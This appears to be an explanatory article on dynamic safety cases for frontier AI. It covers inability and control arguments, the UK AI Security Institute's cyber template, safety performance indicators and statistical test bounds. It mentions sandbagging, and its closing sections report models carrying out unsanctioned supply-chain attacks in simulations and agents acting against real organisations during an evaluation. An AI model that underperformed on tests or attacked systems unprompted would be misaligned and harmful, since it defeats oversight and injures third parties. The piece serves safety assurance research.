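# Dynamic safety case proposals for frontier AI models since 2023

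## What a safety case is and how it goes out of date

A safety case is a document in which a developer or operator argues, step by step and with evidence for each step, that its system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways, usually before somebody decides whether the system may operate. Since 2024, researchers, government bodies and developers have been trying to do the same for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Within a few months, a developer may retrain one of these models, connect it to new software and open it to new customers, so an argument that was sound at first can soon become wrong. Dynamic safety cases are meant to address this by having the people responsible monitor the claims and revise them throughout the system's life.

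The UK nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). In other sectors, such as petrochemicals and transport, assurance long meant following design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to question that approach because following rules did not push developers to assess their own systems thoroughly, according to Buhl, Sett and colleagues' *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). With a safety case, reviewers presume that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue for an outcome, such as a risk below a stated level, rather than just list the tests it ran. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, though most practitioners consider it effective.

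Claims, arguments, evidence (CAE) is a notation in which each claim rests on an argument that links it to sub-claims or to evidence. Suppose a developer wants to release a chatbot, a language model that answers in text and has no access to other software. One corner of its safety case might run as follows (the example and its numbers are invented):

- Claim: the chatbot cannot take a person with no hacking experience through a break-in to a company network.
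- Argument: the novice would need the chatbot's help with two steps, getting into one machine and moving from there to others, and a chatbot that fails at simplified versions of these steps will fail at the real ones.
- Sub-claims: the chatbot fails at simplified versions of the first step, and at simplified versions of the second.
- Evidence: out of 40 practice exercises for each step, the chatbot solved none for the first and one for the second.

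A score of one in 80 supports a safety claim only if the argument connects the two, and a critic would challenge that connection. For example, the exercises may have used up-to-date software, while many real companies run machines that nobody has patched for years. This objection is a defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. The other common notation, goal structuring notation, shows the same reasoning as a flow chart, with claims ("goals") in rectangles and the strategies that connect them in parallelograms.

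### The two papers of 2024

Two papers brought safety cases to frontier AI. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues published *Safety Cases* in March 2024, and Buhl and colleagues published theirs seven months later. Feakins and colleagues argue that both papers borrow too little from safety engineering, but also note their influence on the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus on research priorities, which both use them to define "safety case".

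Clymer and colleagues consider only catastrophes, on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. A developer has to show that the probability of one stays below a threshold, for example 0.1%. They sort the possible arguments into four kinds and compare them to reasons a robber will not steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm in any realistic setting, just as an infant could not steal the diamond. In a control argument, the developer grants that the model has some dangerous ability but relies on restrictions such as monitoring or isolation, which correspond to keeping the robber in jail. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model would not cause the harm even if it could, like a robber who could take the diamond but does not steal. In a deference argument, the developer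 relies on a credible AI adviser, which might one day vouch for another system as a head of security vouches for the diamond. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the four in this order as models grow more powerful.

Inability arguments come first because developers can already make them. A red team, a group of testers who play the attacker, lists the ways in which a user or the model itself could cause the harm. It then builds proxy tasks, which are safe substitutes for the dangerous act, such as answering questions about bioweapon development instead of building a weapon. The testers fine-tune the model, training it further on worked examples of these tasks, and check whether it still fails. The argument also depends on two premises that test results alone cannot settle. The red team must be roughly as inventive as the people it imitates, and the model must stay incapable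 even as it learns or as others modify it during what Clymer and colleagues call the deployment window.

The deployment window is the period for which the system operates in its stated setting. A safety case is therefore a forecast that covers only this window. To extend it, the developer needs a reassessment, much as a nuclear operator has to renew a licence. Clymer and colleagues also want auditors to monitor the system continuously and revoke its certification immediately if new evidence invalidates the case.

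Buhl and colleagues are more interested in what the document should contain. They name four components:

- Objectives are the requirements that define "safe enough". Their sample objective is a probability below one in ten million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths.
- Arguments explain why the evidence gives sufficient reason to think that the developer has met the objectives.
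- Evidence covers test results, expert consultations, red-team reports and forecasts.
- Scope states the conditions under which all this holds: the system, its safeguards, who has access, for how long, and which changes call for an updated case.

No test of a language model can directly measure a risk of one in ten million. Buhl and colleagues accept that early safety cases may have to use a substitute for that measurement, such as a capability threshold that the model must not cross. Whether such a safety case holds then depends on how good the capability tests are.

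Scope is the component most relevant to change. In the sample case, the developer leaves room for two kinds of improvement after the tests: a year's expected progress in prompting and in the software around the model, and further training worth 10% of the computation spent on pre-training. Once the model has used up these buffers, the developer must prepare a new case. The buffers are a validity boundary, a set of stated conditions outside which the safety case no longer holds. The training buffer is easy to monitor, since a developer can count its own computation. Progress in prompting and software is much harder to track, because the year's allowance is itself an estimate, and somebody would have to keep measuring the model with the latest techniques to know how much of it was left. Buhl and colleagues offer the sample only as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound.

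They also treat the safety case as a living document. After release, the developer should track metrics that bear on particular claims. Engineers call such a metric a safety performance indicator when it has a threshold attached. For instance, if the case assumes that the model refuses harmful requests at a certain rate, the developer should measure the actual rate among real users. The developer could update the case on a regular schedule or when something triggers a re-evaluation, such as the discovery of a new jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that gets a model past its safeguards).

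### Capability and propensity

A model's propensities are what it tends to do, as distinct from its capabilities, which are what it can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but favours one gender. This bias leads to poor allocations, and a test of the system's planning skill would not reveal the cause.

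Capabilities and propensities are also modelled differently. In the standard model of a capability test, a system with capability $\theta$ solves a task of difficulty $b$ with probability $\sigma(a(\theta - b))$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $a$ sets the steepness of the curve. The probability is one half when capability equals difficulty, and it always rises with capability. For propensities, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves, so that success is likely only when the propensity is inside a band $[b_l, b_u]$. One of their test items offers 10 dollars for certain, 30 dollars with a probability of 50%, or 500 dollars with a probability of 1%. The second option is correct because it has the highest expected value, 15 dollars against 10 and 5 for the others. A model with too little risk aversion gets the item wrong by choosing the 500 dollars, and one with too much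 gets it wrong by choosing the 10.

An inability argument depends on the one-sided shape of the capability curve. With $a = 1$, a model whose capability is three units below a proxy task's difficulty solves that task about 5% of the time. It would succeed at a real attack two units harder less than 1% of the time. Failure at the easier task therefore limits how likely success is at the harder one, provided that both tasks draw on the same ability. A propensity gives no such limit, since a model can fall outside the band on either side. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, but these were mild tendencies, such as a preference for red over blue, which the researchers had induced by prompting.

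An inability argument needs evidence only about capability. Harm requires both an ability and an inclination, and the inclination can come from either the model or a malicious user, so showing that the ability is missing is enough. In Buhl and colleagues' wording, the system is not capable enough to cause serious harm "even if it attempts to". Control arguments make a similarly pessimistic assumption about motives. Only a trustworthiness argument has to establish what a model is disposed to do.

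*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that standard assessments are inadequate for language models that act as agents, because their answers in tests may not reflect how they behave in deployment.

Inability arguments still depend on propensity in one way, because a model inclined to underperform on tests, a behaviour known as sandbagging, would appear less capable than it is. Clymer and colleagues propose fine-tuning on the proxy tasks as a safeguard, but they concede that the assumptions behind it are not well understood.

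### What puts a case out of date

The most obvious cause is that the developer, or someone else, changes the model. If the developer of the invented chatbot trains it further on the support tickets of network engineers, it may get much better at moving between machines, and the old test results would no longer describe it. Clymer and colleagues imagine a model that learns continuously from its users and, after hundreds of conversations with biology professors, works out steps towards a weapon that were previously unknown to it. If a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, anyone can train it further.

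The scaffolding around a model (its tools, memory, prompts and other agents) can also change while the weights stay fixed. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) describe a coding agent that writes a script for running tests in isolation and reuses it in later rounds. With the same model, the agent can now make repairs that it previously had no way to check. They argue that frozen weights guarantee an eventual ceiling on what such an agent can achieve, but not that its behaviour will be steady before it reaches that ceiling. They observe that current safety frameworks do test models with good scaffolding but schedule reassessments around training, so a scaffold rewritten between reassessments goes unexamined. Their central claim remains a hypothesis. They specified an experiment that would test it by adding scaffold features one at a time to a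 fixed model, but did not run it.

The weaker claim that scaffolding affects safety at all has firmer support. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites an evaluation by Yin and colleagues of embodied agents on 750 tasks, in which the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of underlying model did.

A change in use can also make a safety case out of date, even if the model and scaffolding stay the same. The invented claim is about people with no hacking experience. If security professionals start to subscribe, some users will be able to get into the first machine by themselves and will want help only with the second step, where the chatbot had already solved an exercise. Cases that rely on safeguards face another problem, which Clymer and colleagues call distribution shift. The public may collectively spend far more effort looking for jailbreaks than the evaluators did.

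The way a system is used can also drift gradually from what its safety case assumes. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, discuss an aircraft that taxis itself, using a neural network to estimate its position from optical sensors. In their example, the target is at most one sideways departure from the runway per million taxi operations. To get more aircraft through in good weather, the operator lets them stray further from the centreline or waits longer before switching off a faulty component. Each change contradicts a claim in the approved safety case, but no accident follows, so nobody counts it as a violation and the risk rises unnoticed. Engineers call this practical drift. An AI developer would make the same kind of trade-off if it raised the alarm threshold on its misuse monitor because staff could not keep up with the alerts.

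Better elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do, can reveal that a claim is false even when neither the system nor its users have changed. Suppose that a year after release an outside tester asks the same chatbot to write out a plan before each command, and it now solves 15 of the 40 exercises on the first step. The claim was already false on the day of release, but the developer had no way of knowing. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, had a similar effect across the field, substantially raising what language models could do in practice. Fine-tuning can also miss abilities, for instance when there are too few worked examples or when the model would have solved the task by a route they did not show. Clymer and colleagues therefore ask for a margin of safety, which testers demonstrate by showing that the model fails even at much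 easier versions of the task.

Traditional assurance leaves little room for such discoveries. In their slides *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) describe a static view in which an argument that needs updating during operation was invalid from the start. That standard may work well for a bridge or a boiler, but it would invalidate nearly every safety case for a language model, because developers keep learning what a model can do long after they build it.

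Lastly, the world around the system can change. If somebody published a free tool that got a novice into the first machine automatically, the chatbot's scores would stay the same, but the argument's assumption that a novice needs its help with both steps would no longer hold. Theft of the weights would be more drastic, because the developer could no longer withdraw the model, which is the fallback Clymer and colleagues have in mind when they suggest monitoring progress in scaffolding after release. Outside changes can also make a case too pessimistic, for example if defenders use similar models to repair their networks first. Buhl and colleagues list the defensive use of capabilities among the open questions for inability arguments.

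A rule that reopened the safety case with every new version of the model would catch the chatbot retrained on support tickets but miss nearly all the other examples. The alternative is to tie the argument to measurements from operation. This idea comes from systems engineering, where Denney, Pai and Habli coined the term "dynamic safety case" in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), with an example from aviation. They wanted engineers to keep recalculating their confidence in a case and to update its reasoning before accidents happen. For example, one rule in Habli's slides *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance* removes a branch of the argument if traffic grows denser than that branch assumed. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) points out that the original work did not describe how to define the monitors or how to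 respond when one detects a violation. A decade after the term was coined, Buysse, Tloul and colleagues still found practical applications scarce in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (2025).

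## The UK AI Security Institute's cyber inability template

In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and five colleagues set out an inability argument for cyberattacks claim by claim, with the evidence each claim would need and the ways it could fail. Three of the seven worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and four at the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests frontier models and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The template uses a hypothetical system, which a developer would replace with its own model, tests and results.

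### The institute's safety case programme

The institute had taken up safety cases a few months earlier. In its August 2024 post *Safety cases at AISI*, it reasoned that existing models were too weak to cause the most severe harms, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so a developer could argue for their safety from capability tests alone. Much more capable models might need other arguments and evidence. Developers also differed in their approach to safety, and each could tailor a safety case to its own system and setting. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had by then both mentioned safety cases in their plans for high-capability models.

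The institute did not believe that anyone could yet write a full safety case for such models. It planned sketches instead, in which researchers set out the argument for a particular safety method in detail and make assumptions about experiments that nobody has run. It also wanted to be a hub where developers and outside groups could share sketches and look for flaws in them. It had already begun to work with two AI companies and with research groups such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research. Researchers disagreed widely, for example about whether capable models would try to subvert safety measures. The institute took this disagreement as a reason to start early, since critics can respond to specific claims once an argument is published.

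The plan concentrated on loss of control, but the November 2024 template deals with misuse. Goemans and colleagues chose cyberattacks because researchers understood the risk fairly well, and they chose to argue from inability because that is the simplest argument. They thought developers were already relying on it, often implicitly, when they cited capability tests to justify a release.

Three months later, in *Safety cases: A scalable approach to frontier AI safety*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues (2025) argued more generally that safety cases can help show decision-makers that a system is safe and help companies keep the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which developers made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describe the procedure in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (2025). A writer sends the safety case to a red team, which either returns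 it with objections or passes it to a decision-maker, who can also send it back.

The template paper is much less specific about what happens after release. An engineering team could consult an "evolving safety case" during development. If somebody posted a new jailbreak on social media, an incident response team could reread the launch safety case to decide whether the safeguards were still good enough. The paper does not specify who would have to correct the case if the jailbreak disproved one of its claims.

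Feakins and colleagues make a similar complaint about Hilton and colleagues' paper, saying it covers the steps before deployment in minimal detail. They also object to dividing a safety case into components, such as a separate case for pre-training, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. They read the paper as implying that arguments about a developer's organisation and training culture matter only for low-capability systems. They disagree, and suggest that a careful organisation matters more when the system is more capable and opaque.

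By May 2025 the institute was using sketches largely to plan its own research. According to AISI's *Our Research Agenda* (2025), its teams write them to find gaps in current methods and then design studies to fill those gaps. One sketch concerns a hypothetical AI agent that a company uses internally and that must not leak sensitive information. One of its three main claims, and the one most exposed to later change, is that the control measures work at least as well in deployment as in testing. AISI's alignment team planned its work the same way, and the institute published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), named after a training method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. That month it also published an example case for misuse safeguards that includes a running estimate of risk.

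There is little public sign of the programme in 2026. The last post filed under "Safety Cases" on AISI's blog dates from February 2025, and no post from 2026 mentions safety cases in its title or summary. In a job advertisement from about the start of 2026, AISI listed its safety case papers among previous publications. The job was to work on risk models and mitigations, with Benjamin Hilton as the hiring manager. Research may well be continuing internally. AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* (2024) ended by inviting developers to try the template on real systems, and none of the blog's summaries mentions a developer that did.

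### From the top claim to a test score

The argument runs from a broad claim down to a test result. With the labels that Goemans and colleagues use, the main line of their worked example is:

- C1.1: deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
- C2.1: it poses no such risk through conventional attacks.
- C3.1: it cannot uplift a technical non-expert in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure, such as power or water supply.
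- C4.1 and C4.2: it stays below set thresholds on two suites of test tasks, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them.
- C7.1: in a given test set-up, it scored below the threshold.

Each step down this list holds only under an assumption, which Goemans and colleagues write into the diagram as a claim of its own.

In the top-level claim, they do not put a number on "unacceptable" risk because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test results to a numerical threshold. Somebody else has to weigh the benefits and decide how much risk is acceptable. The template also covers only cyber risk. A full safety case would need similar arguments about other domains, such as biological weapons and loss of control, and assurance that individually acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one. They expect developers to turn to governments and other third parties for that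 assurance.

The next step splits cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. Goemans and colleagues offer no evidence that these categories cover every attack, because they treat the two as logical opposites. They define conventional attacks as those using techniques that are "well-understood and currently observed", and novel attacks as those using speculative AI capabilities for methods that are still unknown. An attack that researchers have described but no criminal has yet tried fits neither definition. A developer could close this gap by counting every attack that is not conventional as novel, but the novel branch would then have to cover more.

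For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each combining a threat actor, a way of doing harm and a target. The actors form seven tiers, from a novice without technical skills to a well-resourced state. The system provides uplift if it raises an actor to the level of a higher tier. The technical non-expert in C3.1 might be a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The system must not raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, who has one to three years of professional experience.

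The developer has to test at least the easiest risk models and may then assume that an AI model that fails those would also fail the harder ones. This assumption holds only if tasks get harder for AI models in the same order as they do for people. An AI model that was poor at improvising on a live network but good at finding flaws in thousands of lines of code could fail the easy scenario and still help a skilled attacker. The definition of uplift also leaves out scale. A system that let an apprentice attack a thousand targets instead of ten would not count as providing uplift, because the apprentice would not move up a tier. Goemans and colleagues list this as a question for further research.

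The developer then turns each risk model into proxy tasks. The example uses capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a prepared system. Software can mark these by checking the string. The tasks have to resemble or predict the steps of a real attack, and the score threshold has to be set where a higher score would make a practical difference to an attacker. Ideally, the developer would set it by measuring how non-experts and apprentices do on the same tasks with only an internet search, though volunteers may lack the motivation of real attackers. Goemans and colleagues also suggest outside validation, because evaluators under commercial pressure could pick tasks that the system does badly on.

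Finally, the developer has to show that the low score reflects the system's limits and not a weak test. It can have people solve the tasks with the system's help, or let an agent built on the system work alone or with hints. Testing an agent is important because an attacker with some technical skill could build one and achieve more with it than by chatting with the model. Testers should elicit the system's capabilities as well as the threat actor foreseeably could. For the most sophisticated actors, this means using the best available prompts, tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning, and improving them until further effort brings little gain.

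Some attackers will still have advantages that the testers lack, such as unpublished scaffolding or a state's private database of vulnerabilities to fine-tune on. Goemans and colleagues address both problems by setting the threshold conservatively. The margin below the threshold therefore has to cover several unknowns at once, and scores closer to the threshold leave less room for all of them. AISI drew the same conclusion when it introduced the template, saying that confidence in an inability argument should fall as results approach the threshold.

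The template cannot express this loss of confidence, because each claim is either true or false. Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions could give each claim a probability. If an argument had five independent steps, each held with 90% confidence, confidence in the conclusion would be only 59%.

### The claim about novel attacks

No developer can test for attacks that nobody has thought of. Under C2.2, the claim about novel attacks, Goemans and colleagues therefore rely on what the developer would do after release, and this is where they deal with revision. They ask for three kinds of evidence:

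- Monitoring: the developer watches the system, its downstream use and the wider threat landscape, probably with help from government and specialist firms.
- A revision protocol: a policy document, attached to the safety case, sets out how the developer will update the case when circumstances change.
- An emergency protocol: the developer has a procedure for taking the system offline promptly if there is evidence that the case is failing.

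Feakins and colleagues object that C2.2 rests directly on evidence with no argument, which in their view misses a core aspect of the notation. Other claims in the template also rest directly on evidence, but this does little harm when the claim hardly goes beyond the evidence, as with C7.1 and its test results. C2.2 goes far beyond its evidence, because a company can have all three procedures in place and still be too slow to stop a new kind of attack.

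The missing argument is not hard to supply. Novel attacks would pose no unacceptable risk if the developer could notice one, decide what to do and stop it before the harm became unacceptable. This gives a condition on time:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

Here $t_{\text{harm}}$ is the time from the first attack until the harm becomes unacceptable. Each term on the left can become a sub-claim with its own evidence. For example, the developer could hire outsiders to stage an unfamiliar attack and record how long its monitoring team takes to notice. The right-hand side is harder to support because it requires estimating how fast an unknown attack would do damage.

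Goemans and colleagues name two defeaters for C2.2, each of which affects a term in this inequality. Harm may occur faster than the people monitoring can react, which makes $t_{\text{harm}}$ too short. Developers also have strong incentives not to shut down a product, which lengthens $t_{\text{decide}}$. The template answers neither defeater, though Goemans and colleagues say a full safety case would need to answer both.

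The repair therefore works only for a model that the developer hosts itself, and only if the developer has measured its own response time. A developer cannot recall copies of open weights, so $t_{\text{stop}}$ has no upper limit for an open-weight model. Even for a hosted model, the protection may be brief. AISI reported in 2026 that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The repair also turns C2.2 into a claim about how quickly a company reacts, which is closer to a control argument than to an inability argument.

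The conventional branch has no comparable provision for revision. Goemans and colleagues suggest that evaluators watch public leaderboards for better scaffolding to keep their elicitation up to date, but they place the revision protocol under C2.2 and describe it as a response to novel risks. If a new scaffold took an already released model past the threshold on ordinary hacking tasks, C2.1 would no longer be supported, but nothing in that branch would require the developer to reopen it. A later proposal, the Dynamic Safety Case Management System, adds triggers for such cases to a template of this kind.

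### How the conclusion aged

The threshold in the worked example is apprentice level. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), models were completing apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and began to complete expert-level ones, which typically require more than ten years of experience, in 2025. The report defines apprentice level as less than one year of experience, while the template defines it as one to three years. Still, by the end of 2025, a developer with a leading model would have struggled to argue that the model could not raise a data analyst to apprentice level.

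At that point, a developer could still have made the narrower inability claim that its model might solve single exercises but could not carry an attack through. According to techUK's summary of the findings, *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), models still had trouble with realistic challenges that require success at several consecutive stages.

The institute tests this with cyber ranges, simulated networks on which an agent has to complete a long sequence of steps. One range requires a 32-step attack. In early 2026 AISI tested seven models on two such ranges, and in April it found significant improvement on multi-step attacks in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Soon afterwards, and within five months of the Trends Report, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks. A simulated network may be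 easier to attack than a real one, where staff respond to alarms, so these results do not prove that the models could break into a power company. But a developer making a safety case has to show that they could not, and it can no longer do that by arguing that models fail at long attacks.

In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Over six months, this means growth by a factor of

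$$2^{6/4.7} \approx 2.4$$

Suppose a developer's newest model could complete tasks half as long as the threshold allows. If the developer kept pace with this trend, a model it released six months later would exceed the threshold. The trend therefore limits how many releases in a row a developer can defend with the same template and threshold. It describes successive models, so it does not imply that an already released model becomes more capable. By May 2026, AISI reported that the doubling had become faster and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends, so a developer that had planned its retests around the February figure would have retested too late.

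Scores also depend on how much computation the testers allow. AISI found in 2026 that raising the usual caps changed the measured capability of agents and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. A developer can therefore infer little from a low score under a cap about attackers who can use more computation. Goemans and colleagues count the computing budget among the conditions of a realistic test, but a developer would also have to state it as part of the case's validity boundary. Their reassurance about sandbagging has weakened too. In 2024 they thought current models very unlikely to be capable of it, but six months later AISI wrote that recent models had shown early signs of related capabilities.

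For at least one leading model, the developer no longer claims inability. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. Two days later, it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI's case for release now depends on the model's restrictions, which makes it a control argument. The inability template cannot truthfully be applied to this model, but it remains usable for weaker ones. AISI had said from the start that more capable systems would need more complex arguments.

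In the same post, AISI expected these more complex arguments to usually still contain a smaller claim of inability. A developer that relies on safeguards against misuse has to argue that the system cannot intentionally cause harm, since a filter on users' requests does not stop a model that acts on its own. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that victims then install) in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) puts the rate at 29.2% of runs for a pre-release version without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

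According to AISI, agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, and the institute later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack. Every risk model in the template has a human attacker. Goemans and colleagues left systems that act autonomously to future research because such capabilities were still speculative. If a model can carry out such an attack unprompted, its developer can no longer make even the smaller claim of inability. The developer needs evidence about the model's propensity to attack, which a capture-the-flag score does not provide.

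## The Dynamic Safety Case Management System and its indicators

Under the cyber inability template, a developer should revise its safety case when novel attacks appear, but the template has no such rule for a model that gets better at ordinary hacking. In December 2024, a month after the template came out, Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues proposed a more general mechanism, the Dynamic Safety Case Management System (DSCMS), in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) summarise it as a concept for systematic, semi-automated revision of a safety case over time. They say it links claims to live metrics through "Checkable Safety Arguments" and safety performance indicators (SPIs), because evidence needs constant refreshing as a model's behaviour and deployment change. They mention a demonstration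 on a cyber-related template but no use on a deployed model.

Both devices come from automated-vehicle research, to which Carmen Cârlan, the proposal's lead author, had contributed. Checkable arguments detect claims that no longer match the engineering documents, for example after a requirement changes, while SPIs detect claims that no longer match the vehicle's behavior on the road. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) had already combined them in "live safety cases", in which software checks claims against the latest evidence and identifies which parts of the argument a change affects.

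### What makes a metric a safety performance indicator

UL 4600, a 2020 safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to use safety performance indicators (SPIs). *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a metric that has a threshold and bears on a particular claim in a safety case. Its value must be measured, not calculated theoretically. A metric that lacks either a threshold or a claim is an ordinary performance indicator.

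How smoothly a car takes corners is an example of an ordinary indicator. Passengers care about it, but it may have little to do with crashes. Even a metric that sounds relevant to safety may not qualify as a safety performance indicator (SPI). If one camera misses 1% of the objects in front of it, whether that is good enough depends on what the other sensors detect. Similarly, a model's published score on a hacking benchmark is a performance metric. It becomes part of an SPI only if the safety case contains a claim that fails above a stated score.

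An SPI is true or false at any given time. According to Koopman and Kane, a true SPI supports its claim and a false one falsifies it. A false SPI means that the engineers overlooked something, such as a reason why the claim might fail or an assumption that does not hold in the real world, and they have to repair the argument. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* points out that a claim can also be false while its SPI is true, because the SPI catches only some of the ways the claim could fail. For instance, a chatbot's refusal rate on English requests would stay the same if somebody found that it complied in Welsh.

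SPIs therefore do a different job from the evidence already in the case. Wagner and Carlan describe evidence as supporting a claim, usually before an assessment, while SPIs detect situations in which the claim might be false. They also distinguish two types of SPI:

- Lagging SPIs measure harm or near misses that have already happened, such as crashes and traffic violations. They usually belong to claims near the top of the argument.
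- Leading SPIs measure things that may predict harm, such as how often a sensor fails. They belong to claims lower down.

UL 4600 does not allow a developer to rely on lagging SPIs alone, since these only measure losses that have already happened. It also strongly recommends comparing the leading metrics' predictions with later lagging results, and recalibrating the leading metrics accordingly. This would be difficult for a frontier model. Car developers can learn from frequent minor collisions, but a developer that wants to prevent attacks on power stations hopes never to record one. Attackers also have no reason to report that a model helped them. The developer may therefore have a leading indicator, such as a score on cyber tasks, but no outcomes to calibrate its threshold against.

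Another weakness is coverage. Large safety cases contain too many claims for each to have its own SPI, so gaps are likely. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* proposes "meta-SPIs", which monitor the SPIs themselves. One of them detects losses that occurred without any breach lower in the argument. Such a loss means that the existing SPIs gave no early warning and that engineers need better ones. However, this meta-SPI only reacts after a loss, which is too late if the loss is catastrophic.

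### How a checkable argument flags a change

Engineers usually write the claims of a safety case in ordinary sentences. Cârlan and Ratiu (2020), in *FASTEN.Safe*, note that this is flexible but makes the claims ambiguous and prevents automation. Someone then has to review the case by hand, which is slow and error-prone.

Cârlan, Petrișor and colleagues, in *Checkable Safety Cases*, replace some of these sentences with claims of fixed types. A claim of the type "requirement satisfaction", for example, contains a link to an entry in the list of requirements, so software can work out which claims a change to that list affects. They try this on a system that drives a car through city intersections, and show what happens when the engineers edit the requirements:

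- The engineers delete a requirement to detect potholes and small objects. The claim that the system satisfies it now has a broken link.
- They add a requirement after deciding to use cameras at short range. No claim in the safety case covers it, so the software warns that the argument is incomplete.
- They change "medium range zone" to "long range zone" in another requirement. The software marks the earlier verification results as outdated, and the engineers have to verify the design again.

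In the pothole example, the engineers deleted the requirement because detecting such small objects made the system perform worse. The software can report that a claim has lost its requirement, but a person has to decide whether a car that ignores potholes is safe.

An older tool marked every part of the safety case connected to the changed element, which Cârlan and colleagues consider too conservative. Their own checks warn only about particular kinds of change to particular kinds of claim. This produces fewer false alarms but misses changes that nobody anticipated, for which they suggest using the older tool.

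The developer of a language model could link its claims to a list of threat actors, a set of test suites, and a record of the model's version, system prompt and tools. If the developer added a threat actor, the software would prompt it to add a claim about that actor. If the developer gave the model a new tool, the software would mark the old test results as outdated, even without retraining. This would improve on a schedule that ties reassessment to training.

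The method is likely to be less useful for a language model than for a car, for two reasons. First, in the intersection example, software produces much of the evidence by checking a formal design against formal requirements, and can repeat the check after each change. A language model has no such design, and although the developer can rerun a capability test automatically, people still have to do the elicitation. Second, the checks only respond to changes in linked documents. If an outside researcher discovers a better way of prompting the model, none of the developer's documents change and no warning appears.

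Cârlan and colleagues also expect that fast-moving projects will have to restrict which changes they make. They describe changes to the operating context as usually undesirable because they affect the whole argument. A carmaker can limit its system to certain roads, but the developer of a general-purpose model has much less control over the operating context because customers keep finding new uses for the model.

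### One success in 40 tasks

Suppose a safety case contains the claim that a model solves under 10% of expert cyber tasks (the example is invented). The developer tests the model on 40 tasks, a small sample of those an expert might face. Comparing the raw score with 10% would be a mistake, because a model with a true success rate of 12% could easily solve only two or three of the 40 and so score below 10%.

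A better SPI uses the one-sided 95% upper bound, which is the highest true rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result. If the model solves $k$ of $n$ tasks, the bound $p_u$ satisfies

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p_u^{\,i}\,(1-p_u)^{n-i}=0.05$$

A model with a true success rate of $p_u$ would solve $k$ tasks or fewer only 5% of the time. If the model solves none of the 40 tasks, then $(1-p_u)^{40}=0.05$, so the bound is 7.2% and the claim has support. If it solves just one, the bound is 11.3% and the claim loses its support, even though the raw score is only 2.5%.

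This does not quite fit Koopman and Kane's definition, under which a breach falsifies the claim. One success in 40 tasks means only that the test can no longer rule out a true rate above 10%. To show with the same confidence that the claim is false, the model would have to solve at least eight tasks. With one to seven successes, the test neither supports nor refutes the claim. Koopman and Kane permit SPIs with more than two values if the safety case uses a matching logic, and this example needs three: supported, unsupported and refuted. The developer bears the burden of proof in a safety case, so an unsupported claim has to be reopened just as a refuted one does.

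The small number of tasks also causes false alarms. A model with a true rate of 2% is well within the claim, but it has a 55% chance of solving at least one of the 40 tasks. More tasks would help:

| Tasks in the test | Most successes that keep the bound under 10% | Chance of a breach if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 55% |
| 46 | 1 | 23% |
| 100 | 4 | 5% |
| 200 | 12 | under 0.1% |

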